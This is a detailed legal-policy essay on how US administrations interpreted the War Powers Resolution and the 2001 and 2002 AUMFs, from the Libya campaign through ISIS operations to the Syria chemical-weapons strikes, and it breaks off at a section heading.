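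The executive branch offered a narrower definition of hostilities two years later. Congress asked for it while a House subcommittee was examining the evacuations of Phnom Penh and Saigon and the fight over the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship that Cambodian forces had seized. Monroe Leigh, the State Department's legal adviser, and Martin Hoffmann, the Pentagon's general counsel, replied in a letter of June 5, 1975, that hostilities meant a situation in which American units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy units. They said imminent hostilities meant a serious risk that hostile fire would endanger American forces. They cautioned that "hostilities" could be defined usefully only in relation to an actual set of facts.

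The House committee's definition of hostilities covered fighting that had broken out or was likely to, while Leigh and Hoffmann's required the two sides to be shooting at each other. A drone strike on a tank whose crew never sees the drone is hostilities under the committee's definition but arguably not under Leigh and Hoffmann's.

Later officials narrowed the meaning of "hostilities" further. In 1980 OLC wrote that the resolution was mainly concerned with "full military engagements" and did not necessarily cover sporadic attacks on American forces stationed abroad. In 1993 the State Department told a member of Congress that "intermittent military engagements" did not require a withdrawal under the 60-day rule.

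Just Security argues that the 1973 report deserves more weight than the 1975 letter, because the committee was explaining a bill that Congress then passed over a veto, while Leigh and Hoffmann spoke for the executive branch, which had tried to stop it. Koh relied instead on Senator Jacob Javits, a main sponsor of the resolution, who had said that Congress was accepting "a whole body of experience and precedent without endeavoring specifically to define it". When a House member called the word "hostilities" "a very fuzzy area", Javits agreed and said the president would decide. A committee report is not part of the statute, and Javits's remarks do support some presidential discretion. That discretion is easiest to defend in doubtful cases, such as a naval patrol near a hostile coast, and much harder to defend when missile strikes continue for months.

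### How Obama decided

Around May 10, Robert Bauer, the White House counsel, told Obama that he had a "looming" legal problem, according to Goldsmith (2018). Goldsmith's paper, *Executive Branch Crisis Lawyering and the "Best View"*, draws on *Power Wars*, a book by the journalist Charlie Savage. Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, implied that the strikes could not lawfully continue after May 20. He thought the administration would have a stronger case if it stopped them and pulled back to refueling and surveillance. Krass, OLC's acting head, appeared to agree, as did the National Security Council's top lawyer and a more junior State Department lawyer working on the question. But under Johnson's plan, NATO's aircraft would have been in much greater danger without American weapons.

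Savage had broken the story in the *New York Times* that June, in an article Truthout republished as *Two Top Lawyers Lost to Obama in Libya War Policy Debate*. His sources said that both Johnson and Krass had told the White House the American role amounted to hostilities, and that Attorney General Eric Holder supported Krass. The dissenters may have differed over support without strikes. Johnson seems to have thought it could continue, but according to an msnbc.com report that Morrison quotes, OLC also counted sustained support for the NATO campaign as hostilities.

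Bauer and Koh disagreed, arguing that the bombing did not amount to hostilities. Savage's book suggests that Koh devised the theory, but Bauer told Goldsmith that the White House lawyers developed it "in tandem" with Koh's office. Obama adopted the theory and did not change the mission.

The way Obama reached the decision troubled even some lawyers who thought it defensible. The White House asked Krass for OLC's views less formally, alongside those of lawyers in other offices, rather than letting OLC collect the agencies' views and settle the question. After several meetings and calls, the competing analyses went to Obama. A White House spokesman called the process "a full airing of views". Dellinger, who headed OLC under Clinton, called Obama's position "both defensible and consistent with the position of previous administrations" but said the Justice Department should have made the legal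 decision, subject to the president's final say.

Morrison, then a law professor at Columbia, accepted that a president may overrule OLC but argued that he should do so only in the most extreme circumstances. He reasoned that if presidents treat OLC's advice as one opinion among several, the office will start telling them what they want to hear, and outsiders will assume that presidents cite its opinions only when those opinions support them. He thought it would have been especially inappropriate for Obama not to consult OLC on the related question of hostilities, because he had relied on its opinion to start the campaign. Morrison also warned that the press accounts probably came from officials with interests of their own.

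Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two law professors whom Morrison criticizes, saw nothing wrong with this. In their view, OLC's job is to supply legal justifications for the president's important policies, and when it fails, he may treat it as "just another adviser". Morrison's counterexample comes from the George W. Bush administration, when Justice Department leaders refused to certify a warrantless surveillance program as legal and prepared to resign, and the White House agreed to change it. Those leaders would have certified the program if they had seen their job as Posner and Vermeule describe it.

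Bauer later developed a general theory that fits what happened in 2011. Bauer argues that in a national security crisis, OLC should not have sole authority over the legal question, and the White House counsel may lead the legal team. In his view, the lawyers may rely on a reasonable reading of the law, even if it is not the best one, as long as they hold it in good faith and the administration explains it in public. Savage reported that Bauer had described the Libya theory to Obama as "legally available", or in similar words. Bauer told Goldsmith that he considered it a "reasonable" interpretation. In *Law and Process in the Iran Attack* (2025), he acknowledges that the claim was "highly controversial" and says he has defended it in his published reflections on his White House years. He also concedes that the precedents available to a president's lawyers can amount to "a rigged game of justifications".

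The crisis defense fits Libya poorly, because Obama could have calculated the deadline on the day he reported to Congress. A contributor to Just Security's *Power Wars Symposium* makes this point against Richard Pildes, a law professor who had blamed Obama's dilemma on an awkward statute. The contributor argues that a president who meant to comply would have started the campaign only if he expected to finish within 60 days or was confident that Congress would vote for it. Bauer's theory at least requires publicity, and the administration did send Koh to explain its position. But it did not volunteer that OLC disagreed. House Speaker John Boehner had to ask about OLC's view, and the public learned the answer from Savage.

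### Koh's four factors

Koh defended the decision before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on June 28. He had criticized Clinton's lawyers in 1994, but in *Libya and War Powers* (Koh, 2011) he argued that the operation fell outside the 60-day rule because its mission, its exposure of American forces, its risk of escalation and its military means were all limited.

Koh said American forces were playing "a constrained and supporting role" in a NATO-led operation to protect civilians, under a Security Council resolution written for that purpose. He said none of the earlier disputes over the word "hostilities", from Lebanon and Grenada in the 1980s to Somalia in 1993, had involved this combination. He acknowledged that NATO as a whole was fighting harder than the United States but said the time limit applied only to American forces.

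Koh also told the committee that the American contribution had been "critical to the success of the mission", which makes it harder to describe that contribution as minor. The mission had expanded since March. Lugar wrote to Koh that American and allied activity had grown into "an all but declared campaign to drive Qadhafi from power", with attacks on Libya's arsenal, command structure and leaders. Koh replied only that the operation remained limited.

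Koh argued that American forces faced little danger, because there had been no American casualties, no threat of significant ones and no active exchanges of fire. The Pentagon was giving danger pay to crews flying over Libya and to sailors within 110 nautical miles of its coast, but Koh pointed out that troops in Greece, Indonesia and dozens of other countries received similar pay although there were no hostilities there. He also cited earlier cases in which presidents had not applied the 60-day rule even though Americans were dying. Attackers killed four marines in Lebanon in 1983 while the Reagan administration denied that there were hostilities. Nearly twenty Americans died in the invasion of Grenada that year, and more than two dozen in ground combat in Somalia in 1993.

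These precedents are better evidence that presidents were reluctant to admit the clock was running than of what "hostilities" means. American troops in Grenada exchanged fire with opposing units, which is how Leigh and Hoffmann had defined hostilities in 1975, yet by Koh's own account the Reagan administration "did not acknowledge" that hostilities had begun. If Grenada did not count, then presidents have not followed even that narrow definition.

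Koh judged escalation unlikely because the United States had no ground troops in Libya and little prospect of sending any, whereas it had assembled more than 400,000 troops for the 1991 war against Iraq. In his written answers he added that no other country in the region opposed the operation. He also noted that Reagan's lawyers had not applied the time limit to the escort of tankers in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, though it led to repeated combat with Iranian forces. The United States sent no ground troops to Libya, as Koh had forecast, but the war did grow in another way, since the bombing hastened Gaddafi's fall and death that October.

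To show that the means were limited, Koh compared Libya with Kosovo. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days and flew more than 14,000 strike sorties. The United States supplied two-thirds of the aircraft and used over 23,000 weapons. Yugoslav air defenses fired back more than 700 missiles. In Libya after the handover, US allies flew the overwhelming majority of strike missions, and American forces dropped "a tiny fraction" of the munitions they had used in Kosovo. Koh said American forces struck only air defenses and, with Predator drones, "discrete targets."

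The comparison shows that the Libya campaign was much smaller than Kosovo, one of the largest air campaigns of its time. But a far smaller campaign can still involve hostilities, and Koh did not say how many strikes or bombs would change his answer.

He did say that if any of the four elements had been absent, or present to a different degree, "a different legal conclusion might have been drawn". This made his claim narrower and harder to test. Bauer's later article gives a warning about crisis lawyering in general that also applies here. When lawyers say they mean to decide only the case before them, people may suspect that they chose this approach to get the result they wanted.

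### An enemy who cannot shoot back

Lugar also asked Koh whether American forces were engaged in an armed conflict in Libya. Koh answered that for purposes of international law they were. On his reading, then, the United States was in an armed conflict but not in hostilities, although the 1973 report shows that the House committee had chosen "hostilities" as the broader term. Koh replied that the tests were distinct, and that deciding whether there were hostilities required looking at the facts, "particularly the expected dangers that confront U.S. forces". The committee may not have had the technical, international-law meaning of "armed conflict" in mind, so his position does not strictly contradict the report. But it is hard to imagine that its members would have expected American forces to be in an armed conflict without being in hostilities.

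Koh's emphasis on danger to American forces raises the question of whether the War Powers Resolution covers any air war against an enemy who cannot shoot back. American forces face little exposure in such a war by definition, and the risk of escalation will often be low too, because a country that cannot hit American aircraft has few ways to widen the war. The answer then depends on Koh's other two factors, the mission and the means. On his account, the resolution might still apply if the United States led the campaign or bombed on the scale of Kosovo, but it does not cover a small, one-sided campaign under allied command.

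Section 5(b) sets a time limit, but none of Koh's four factors measures how long an operation has lasted. An operation that met his description on the sixtieth day could still meet it after a year. NATO ended its Libya campaign on October 31, more than five months after the deadline.

The text of section 5(b) also poses a problem for Koh's argument, because it requires the president to end whatever use of force the original report covered. Obama's report covered the Libya operation from its first strikes, which were hostilities on almost any definition. Koh's argument therefore works only if the deadline no longer applies once the fighting becomes less intense, and section 5(b) does not list lower intensity among its exceptions.

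The bombing itself helped keep American pilots safe. About two-thirds of the American strikes after the handover targeted Libyan air defenses. If destroying an enemy's defenses helps take a campaign outside the statute, heavier bombing at the start makes it easier to continue without Congress.

Koh gave two reasons for measuring hostilities by the risk to American forces. First, the time limit applies when a president introduces forces "into hostilities", and he took that wording to mean that Congress was thinking about the danger to those forces. Second, the Congress of 1973 had just lived through Vietnam, a war that had become practically impossible to end, and Koh argued that Congress would not be trapped in the same way without ground troops. These reasons capture what worried Congress most, but a statute can cover more than the case that prompted it. Pilots who fly into another country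 to bomb it have entered hostilities in the ordinary sense, even if no one there can hit them.

A more practical defense is that an enemy who knows the deadline can hold out until it passes. Koh warned that a withdrawal would leave Gaddafi free "to wait NATO out" and return to attacking civilians. This is a serious argument against a 60-day limit, but it would apply to almost any war that lasts that long. Nixon argued against automatic deadlines in his veto message, and Congress overrode the veto.

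Some people suspected that the administration also wanted to protect its drone campaign against al-Qaeda, which it might hamper by admitting that drone strikes were hostilities. When Lugar asked about this, Koh answered that the 2001 AUMF already authorized force against al-Qaeda, including by drone, and satisfied the War Powers Resolution. The administration therefore did not need the Libya reading to protect those strikes.

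The *Power Wars* critic predicted that government lawyers would later "dutifully cite this incident" as a valid precedent on what "hostilities" means. Koh's four factors were supposed to limit the precedent's use, but the argument that American forces faced little danger has remained in use longer than the others. In November 2025 the second Trump administration made much the same argument for its strikes on suspected drug boats, which had neither NATO involvement nor a Security Council resolution.

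### The Senate committee's answer, and Yemen

Koh told the senators that congressional leaders shared his view, quoting Speaker Boehner's June 1 statement that the administration had "met the requirements of the War Powers Act". But Boehner had changed his position before Koh testified. On June 16 he cited the drone attacks, the cost of $10 million a day and the bombing of Gaddafi's compounds, and said that denying these were hostilities "just doesn't pass the straight-face test". Senator John Kerry, the committee's chairman, supported Koh's view more firmly, saying that "no American is being shot at".

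Kerry's own committee nevertheless rejected Koh's reading after hearing his argument. Koh had asked it to approve a resolution authorizing limited operations in Libya. With support from both parties, the committee approved legislation stating that American operations since April 4 "constitute hostilities within the meaning of the War Powers Resolution". The finding covered the drone strikes and the attacks on air defenses, as well as the intelligence, logistical support and search and rescue that American forces were giving NATO. The full Senate never passed the legislation, so the finding has no legal force.

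The committee's decision to count logistics and intelligence addressed a question that later came up over Yemen. From 2015 the United States supported a Saudi-led coalition that was bombing the Houthis, a movement that had seized Yemen's capital. American tankers refueled the coalition's aircraft, and American officers gave it intelligence and advice. When senators tried to end this support in 2018, the Defense Department's acting general counsel, William Castle, wrote to the Senate's leaders that the support did not put American forces in hostilities. He relied on the 1975 definition, arguing that the forces supporting the coalition were not exchanging fire with the Houthis.

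The claim was easier to defend than the one about Libya, because in this role Americans refueled the bombers but did not drop the bombs. Johnson had made the same distinction in 2011. The senators' best textual argument was section 8(c) of the War Powers Resolution, which defines "introduction" of American forces to include assigning them to "command, coordinate, participate in the movement of, or accompany" foreign forces that are fighting. The senators read this to cover refueling a coalition's bombers and helping it choose targets.

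Koh had already argued in 2011 that section 8(c) can require a president to report such help but does not start the 60-day clock. Otherwise, he wrote, assigning a single American adviser to a foreign army could force a withdrawal unless Congress voted to let that person stay. Lugar had asked him whether people who gave the Taliban the same kinds of help would be taking part in hostilities. Koh said that this was a separate question under the laws of war and that the answer depended on the facts. In 2019 both houses passed a resolution to end American involvement in the Yemen war. The resolution expressly counted in-flight refueling as hostilities, and President Trump vetoed it.

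## The war against ISIS since 2014: an old statute applied to a new enemy

In 2011 President Obama's lawyers had no statute that authorized bombing Libya, so they had to explain why the 60-day clock did not apply. In September 2014, a month after American aircraft began striking ISIS in Iraq, they concluded that Congress had already authorized the war in the 2001 AUMF, which it had passed against the people behind the September 11 attacks. ISIS, an armed group that had just captured much of northern Iraq, descended from a branch of al-Qaeda, but it had broken with al-Qaeda's leaders and was now fighting them.

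### What the 2001 AUMF requires

The 2001 AUMF lets the president use force against whoever "he determines" took part in or aided the September 11 attacks, or harbored those responsible. The force must be meant to prevent future terrorism against the United States "by such nations, organizations or persons". A target therefore needs a link to the attacks, although the president decides who has one. Al-Qaeda carried out the attacks and the Taliban sheltered it, so both are plainly covered. Congress set no end date and named no countries.

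Congress deliberately left other terrorist groups out of the statute. According to Human Rights First, an American advocacy organization, the executive branch asked in 2001 for open-ended authority to use force against them too, and Congress refused.

The term "associated forces" does not appear in the statute. In an April 2015 speech, *The Legal Framework for the United States' Use of Military Force*, Pentagon general counsel Stephen Preston traced it to litigation over prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. In March 2009 the Justice Department told a court that the power to use force includes the power to detain the enemy. Drawing on the law of war, it claimed authority to hold members of al-Qaeda, the Taliban and "associated forces that are engaged in hostilities against the United States" or its partners. The federal appeals court in Washington adopted that interpretation, and Congress put nearly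 the same words into a defense law for 2012.

Congress and the courts have accepted the concept of associated forces for deciding who can be detained. The executive branch uses the same definition to decide whom to bomb. This is logical, since the power to detain was supposed to follow from the power to use force. But a prisoner can ask a judge to decide whether he belonged to a covered group, while in practice no judge reviews a decision to start bombing one.

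In 2012 Jeh Johnson, Preston's predecessor, set out two conditions for counting a group as an associated force, and Preston repeated them in his speech. The group must be organized and armed and have entered the fight alongside al-Qaeda. It must also be a co-belligerent of al-Qaeda, meaning that it fights on al-Qaeda's side against the United States or its coalition partners. Committing terrorism or sharing al-Qaeda's ideology is not enough. Senior officials decide whether a group qualifies, largely on secret intelligence.

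### Five operations in August and September 2014

ISIS took Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, in June 2014. By early August its fighters were advancing on Erbil, where American diplomats and military advisers were working, and had trapped thousands of Yezidis, a religious minority, on Mount Sinjar without enough food or water. American airstrikes began on August 8. Over the next month Obama ordered five limited operations: to defend Erbil, break the siege of Mount Sinjar, help Iraqi forces retake the Mosul Dam, relieve the besieged town of Amirli, and keep ISIS from taking the Haditha Dam. He reported them to Congress in four letters, citing his Article II authority.

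The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) approved the strikes before they began and explained its reasons in a December 30, 2014 opinion, *Targeted Airstrikes Against the Islamic State of Iraq and the Levant*. Karl Thompson, then the office's principal deputy, applied the two-part test from the Libya opinion. He found three national interests: protecting Americans, helping a partner that had asked for help, and preventing a humanitarian catastrophe.

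Erbil was the easiest case, because Americans were in the path of the advance. At the dams, the danger to Americans was less direct. If the Mosul Dam failed, floodwater could reach Baghdad, where more than 5,000 contractors, 2,000 of them US citizens, worked at the American embassy. The danger to Iraqis was far greater. An Army engineer had estimated that as many as 500,000 people could die. Thompson justified the strikes at Mount Sinjar and Amirli solely by Iraq's request and the threat to civilians, without relying on any danger to Americans.

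The Libya opinion did not settle whether protecting foreign civilians was a national interest in its own right. Thompson accepted that it was, "at least in combination with" one of the other two interests. His precedents included the famine relief mission in Somalia and the bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo, which he described as mainly humanitarian. He admitted that OLC had usually emphasized other interests when it analyzed such operations, but said it had "never suggested" that preventing a catastrophe could not count. The fact that OLC had not ruled this out is weak support for a new rule. Thompson also cited a 2011 directive in which Obama had called the prevention of mass atrocities "a core national security interest", so part of the evidence for the president's judgment was his own earlier statement.

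The public did not learn of the opinion until June 2018, when the Trump administration's lawyers cited it. In *The New OLC Opinion on Syria*, Goldsmith (2018) recalled warning in 2014 that a president who could use force for purely humanitarian reasons that he alone defined would escape one of the last limits in the executive branch's own precedents, at least for attacks from a distance. Thompson stopped just short of allowing force for purely humanitarian reasons, because the Iraqi government had asked for help in all five operations.

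Thompson collected more than a century of examples of the interest in helping a partner, beginning with American troops who landed in Hawaii during riots in 1874. Several involved little or no combat. During a coup attempt in the Philippines in 1989, American aircraft flew cover to keep rebel planes on the ground and never fired. Thompson also cited the Korean War, a much larger example, as a case of defending an ally, while taking "no position" on whether President Truman had needed Congress's approval for a war of that size.

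On the second part of the test, Thompson found that the five operations did not amount to war in the constitutional sense, because Obama had ruled out ground combat and each operation had a narrow aim in a small area. But on September 10 Obama had announced a "systematic campaign of airstrikes" against ISIS in Iraq and, if necessary, Syria. In a footnote Thompson wrote that nobody had asked OLC about that campaign, and that he was not considering whether the same five operations would have been lawful as part of it. The opinion therefore covers only the small missions that came before the larger campaign, which American aircraft had been carrying out for months by December.

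### How the statute removed the deadline

The campaign Obama announced in September was difficult to defend on Article II authority. He offered no end date, and Caroline Krass had written in the Libya opinion that "prolonged and substantial" fighting might need Congress's approval. The War Powers Resolution was a more immediate problem, because Obama had first reported the strikes on August 8 and the 60-day clock would run out on October 7. Harold Koh's argument about Libya would not have helped much, because it depended on American forces playing a supporting role in someone else's campaign, and the United States was leading this one.

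Relying on the 2001 AUMF solved both problems. When Congress has authorized a war, the president does not need to show that the fighting is too limited to count as one. The War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock does not apply either, because the 2001 AUMF counts as specific authorization under that law. The administration also cited the 2002 AUMF, which Congress had passed for the war against Saddam Hussein's Iraq.

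The switch also meant that the fighting could continue if Congress did nothing. A president relying on Article II alone is supposed to stop at the deadline unless Congress authorizes the fighting, whereas a statute without an end date allows it to continue until Congress repeals or narrows the statute, probably over the president's veto.

### Whether ISIS was the same enemy

OLC published no opinion at the time explaining why a 2001 statute covered ISIS. Preston gave the fullest explanation in his 2015 speech, and the White House repeated it in its *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2016).

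The argument rests on the group's history. Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, a militant who had known Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan before 2001, founded a group that began attacking targets in Iraq in 2003. Bin Laden asked him to merge it with al-Qaeda. In 2004 al-Zarqawi publicly pledged allegiance, and bin Laden endorsed him as al-Qaeda's leader in Iraq. The group, then known as al-Qaeda in Iraq, renamed itself the Islamic State of Iraq in 2006. American troops fought it until they left the country in 2011. It became ISIS after expanding into Syria in 2013.

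On this account, the 2001 AUMF had covered ISIS since at least 2004. The administration's lawyers argued that ISIS was an existing enemy that had changed its name, quarreled with al-Qaeda's new leaders and kept attacking Americans, not a group that had recently joined al-Qaeda's side. Preston said that if the split had ended the president's authority, the enemy could control the statute's reach "by splintering into rival factions" while fighting the same war. He conceded that he would be having "a different conversation" if ISIS had appeared from nowhere in 2014 or had at some point renounced violence against the United States.

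Critics argue from the statute's text. Human Rights First points out that Congress authorized force against those responsible for September 11, not their associated forces or successors, and that ISIS did not exist at the time. The administration partly answered this by claiming that ISIS was the same organization as al-Qaeda in Iraq, not a successor to it. But that group, led by al-Zarqawi, did not carry out the September 11 attacks either, and came under the statute by joining al-Qaeda afterwards.

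ISIS also fits only half of the executive branch's own definition of an associated force. It had "entered the fight alongside" al-Qaeda in 2004, but the definition requires a group to be a co-belligerent with al-Qaeda as well, and by 2014 the two were rivals. Preston answered that a group already covered by the statute stays covered for as long as it keeps fighting the United States.

His worry about splintering is reasonable. If al-Qaeda could escape the statute by dividing in two, the authorization would be worthless, and a country at war does not ordinarily stop fighting an enemy because it has fallen out with another enemy. But the statute's reach already depends partly on what the enemy chooses to do. To bring the group under the statute, the administration relied on al-Zarqawi's 2004 pledge, and in 2016 it relied partly on a similar pledge by al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group. If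 making a pledge matters that much, it is hard to explain why breaking it should have no effect. The government's best reply is that the decisive fact was the fighting, which ISIS never gave up. That reply makes sense for the organization in Iraq that American troops had fought for years, but it is much less convincing for branches that formed in other countries after the split.

### Whether Congress agreed by paying

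Congress never voted to authorize a war against ISIS, and an Army captain sued Obama over it in 2016. The administration replied that Congress had funded the campaign knowing exactly what the money was for. Soon after announcing the campaign, Obama asked for $5.6 billion for specified operations against ISIS, and Congress approved it. By December 2016 Congress had approved another $5 billion, nearly all of it in the amounts and categories he had requested. It had also approved weapons and other aid for local forces fighting ISIS and required monthly reports on the campaign's cost.

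In 2000, OLC had treated emergency money for Kosovo as authorization, despite the War Powers Resolution's rule against inferring authorization from military budgets. The Obama administration made a more modest claim about ISIS, that Congress's funding and oversight of the war conveyed support for the president's view that the older statutes already covered it. Congress knew which statutes he was citing and kept funding the war, which is some evidence that it accepted his reading. The evidence is not strong, because a member who thinks a war is unauthorized may still be unwilling to cut off money for troops already fighting it.

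In February 2015, Obama sent Congress a draft authorization for force against ISIS and its associated forces, although he claimed to have that authority already. Preston said that a vote would show the country was united and would let Congress define the scope of the conflict. The administration had also designed the draft to rule out long, large-scale ground combat like that in Iraq and Afghanistan, a limit that the 2001 AUMF lacks. Congress did not pass the draft, and it could let the proposal die without stopping the war because the administration maintained that it already had authority.

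### How far the 2001 AUMF has stretched

In 2015 Preston argued that applying the statute to ISIS had not extended it to a new group. That is true only if ISIS and al-Qaeda in Iraq are the same group. But the administration did add a group soon afterwards. Preston's list had included people in Somalia who belonged to al-Qaeda, and by December 2016 the administration had added al-Shabaab as a whole. Just Security cites Somalia as an example of a "shoot first and apply the AUMF later" approach, in which American forces fight a group, sometimes in defense of local partners, and officials decide afterwards that the statute covered the fighting.

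The first Trump administration did something similar after ISIS fighters attacked American and Nigerien troops in Niger in October and December 2017. The White House's March 2018 *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* concluded that the 2001 AUMF covered the troops' return fire, which was also self-defense. The International Crisis Group, a conflict research organization, notes that nobody had previously understood the statute to apply to those ISIS affiliates. The White House report also cited the statute for airstrikes on ISIS in Yemen and Somalia. Its public version treats all these fighters as part of ISIS and does not trace their own links to al-Qaeda.

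The executive branch also extended the statute to strikes in defense of forces fighting ISIS. In May and June 2017 and again in February 2018, American forces in Syria attacked Syrian government troops and fighters allied with them. Nobody claimed that the Syrian government was associated with al-Qaeda. The Trump administration argued that authority to fight ISIS includes authority to defend American forces and their partners while they fight it. The Biden administration applied the same principle to militias aligned with Iran. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* for 2023 states that both AUMFs cover defending American or partner forces as they carry out the missions those statutes authorize, and it lists six dates that year on which the United States struck such militias.

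Between 2016 and 2026 the White House connected the following enemies to the 2001 AUMF in its public reports.

| Enemy | Where | Link to the statute |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda, including its branches | Afghanistan, Yemen, Syria, Libya | Carried out the September 11 attacks |
| The Taliban and allied groups | Afghanistan | Harbored al-Qaeda or fought beside it |
| Al-Shabaab | Somalia | Associated force of al-Qaeda |
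| ISIS | Iraq, Syria, Afghanistan, Libya, Yemen, Somalia, Niger, Nigeria | Continuation of al-Qaeda in Iraq |
| Syrian government and allied forces | Syria | Threatened forces fighting ISIS |
| Militias aligned with Iran | Iraq, Syria | Attacked or threatened forces fighting ISIS |

A study by the researcher Stephanie Savell produced a higher count of 22 countries, according to the news site Common Dreams (2021). Savell also found that American forces had carried out airstrikes or fought militants in Mali and Tunisia, but that the executive branch had neither cited the 2001 AUMF nor reported the combat to Congress.

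The most recent list of groups covered by the 2001 AUMF is in the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), which reports no change for 2025. The report cites the statute for strikes on two ISIS sites in northwestern Nigeria on December 25, which Nigeria's government had approved, and for continuing operations in Iraq and Syria. But a summary near the start cites the statute only for detention at Guantánamo, and cites Article II for the use of force in Nigeria, Iraq and Syria. This may be careless drafting, since the same paragraph misdates the statute to 2021. The discrepancy still matters legally, because the 60-day clock applies to hostilities that rest on Article II alone.

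### The 2002 AUMF and the killing of Qassem Soleimani

Congress passed the 2002 AUMF so that President George W. Bush could protect the United States against "the continuing threat posed by Iraq". Saddam Hussein's government, the main source of that threat, fell in 2003. Executive branch lawyers maintained that the statute was also meant to help Iraq become a stable democracy and to deal with terrorist threats from its territory. The Obama administration relied on this reading to apply the statute to ISIS in Iraq and, where necessary, in Syria.

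The first Trump administration went further in March 2018. It wrote that the statute covers threats "to, or stemming from, Iraq" but doesn't limit where the president may respond to them, so he could use force in Syria "or elsewhere". It added that Congress had ratified the broader purposes by funding operations in Iraq for several years.

In January 2020 an American drone strike in Baghdad killed Qassem Soleimani, the Iranian general who ran his country's military operations abroad and supported militias in Iraq. The administration cited the 2002 AUMF alongside the president's Article II authority. FCNL (2025), a Quaker lobbying group, calls this a misuse of the statute that Congress never intended. By 2020 Iraq's government was an American partner, so to apply the statute to an Iranian general, the lawyers had to read a threat "posed by Iraq" as any threat to Americans arising in Iraq,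 whoever was behind it.

Article II gave the administration a more natural argument, because OLC had long treated protecting Americans from foreign threats as central to the president's power. But the second part of OLC's test depends on the expected scale of the fighting, and killing one of Iran's most senior commanders could have started a much larger conflict. Because the administration could also cite a statute, it did not have to rely entirely on a forecast of how Iran would respond.

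Congress has since repealed the 2002 AUMF. The House voted for repeal several times, and the Senate passed a bill in 2023 that never became law. In 2025 both chambers put repeal into the annual defense bill, along with repeal of the 1991 Gulf War authorization (Roll Call, *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals*, 2025). In his first term President Trump had threatened to veto repeal of the 2002 AUMF, but he signed the bill on December 18, 2025. The change had no visible effect on the campaign against ISIS, which the administration says continues under the 2001 AUMF.

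### What the 2001 AUMF does not cover

Even on the broadest reading the executive branch has published, the 2001 AUMF authorizes only force that has some connection to the conflict that began on September 11. It covers the groups responsible for the attacks, those who harbored them, and those who joined their fight, including a former partner that keeps fighting the United States. It also allows force against others to protect forces carrying out a mission against those groups. A government or company with no part in that conflict is outside the statute, however dangerous its activities.

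The limit is clearest in Syria, where American forces were already fighting ISIS under the 2001 AUMF. On April 6, 2017, Trump ordered a missile strike on Shayrat, a Syrian airfield whose aircraft had carried out a chemical attack on Syrian civilians. The administration relied on Article II alone for that strike. The following month, it relied on the AUMF when American forces struck pro-government forces that had threatened troops fighting ISIS.

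Calling an enemy a terrorist does not bring it under the statute either. The second Trump administration designated drug trafficking groups as terrorist organizations but justified its attacks on them under Article II, as it did its 2025 strikes on the Houthis in Yemen and on three nuclear facilities in Iran. The *War Powers Resolution Reporting Project*, the Reiss Center's database of presidential reports, shows that Trump also cited only Article II for action against cartels in Ecuador in March 2026 and strikes on Iran in June and July 2026. According to The Washington Times (2025), aides in his first term had suggested that the 2001 AUMF could support an attack on Iran, but he did not cite it when he ordered one.

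Even where the statute does not authorize force, the president can still claim the power to use it. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explained in a memo on the 2001 AUMF that when no statute seems to cover an operation, the executive branch asks whether Article II does, "as interpreted by the executive branch itself".

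## Syria, April 2018: missile strikes on weapons facilities

In April 2018 the United States had about 2,000 troops in Syria fighting ISIS under the 2001 AUMF. That statute gave President Trump no authority to attack the Syrian government's chemical weapons program, so he relied on Article II alone for the attack. In a May 31 opinion on the attack, Steven Engel, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), applied the two-part test from the Libya opinion. He also accepted deterring the use and proliferation of chemical weapons as a new reason for using force without Congress. President Obama's lawyers had considered the same reason in secret more than five years earlier.

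### Obama asks Congress, 2013

Obama had said he would reconsider staying out of Syria's civil war if the government crossed a "red line" by using chemical weapons. In late 2012 lawyers from across his administration wrote a secret 17-page memo on whether he could attack if it did. Savage (2016), in *The Obama Legal Team and the Lawfulness of Attacking Assad*, reports that they listed several national interests he could cite to justify an attack, most notably preserving the global ban on chemical weapons. They did not think he needed a vote in Congress, but after the dispute over the 60-day clock in Libya, they thought it "prudent" to ask for one at the outset.

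In August 2013 the forces of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, killed more than a thousand people with chemical weapons, according to the White House's *President Obama Speaks on Syria* (2013). Obama wanted to respond with limited strikes and no ground troops. On August 31 he announced that he would ask Congress first, but said "I have the authority to carry out this military action" without its approval (LaRotonda and Garcia, *President Obama Seeks Congressional Approval for Syria Action*, 2013). His White House counsel, Kathryn Ruemmler, made the constitutional argument to the *New York Times*, citing "important national interests" in limiting regional instability and enforcing the norm against chemical weapons (Goldsmith, *White House Counsel's Legal Justification for Syria Intervention*, 2013).

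Ruemmler had urged Obama to ask Congress mainly because the case under international law was weak. Obama had no Security Council resolution and no claim of self-defense, and Britain's Parliament had just voted against taking part. She thought a vote in Congress would "enhance the legitimacy" of the attack. Obama also had a constitutional reason to ask, telling his aides that he agreed with the narrower view of presidential power he had taken as a candidate in 2007. Congress never authorized the strikes. Russia brokered a deal to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, which gave Obama what the Hoover Institution calls "an out".

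Obama's decision complicates the argument from past practice. Balkinization's *One More Thing About That New OLC Opinion on Syria* (2018) argues that if presidents' actions shape the meaning of Article II, their decisions not to act must count too. Otherwise, practice becomes "a one-way ratchet" that only adds to their power. Engel did not try to distinguish the 2013 episode, though he could have pointed out that Obama publicly claimed the power even as he declined to use it. That claim makes 2013 poor evidence of a duty to ask Congress. The episode is also poor evidence that Congress had accepted the power, since members never had to respond to its use.

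### Shayrat, 2017

Trump first attacked Syria over chemical weapons on April 6, 2017, two days after a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Two American destroyers fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat airfield. No ally took part, and the administration published no legal opinion. The watchdog group Protect Democracy sued for the records and learned that government lawyers had drafted a seven-page, unsigned memo, probably on the day of the strike. WRAL reported in June 2018 that the administration was keeping the memo's contents secret.

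In his report to Congress on the Shayrat strike, Trump wrote that he had acted partly to "dissuade the Syrian regime from using or proliferating chemical weapons". That strike was the only direct precedent Engel had in his later opinion for using force for that purpose, and the same president had ordered it a year earlier.

### The attack on three sites

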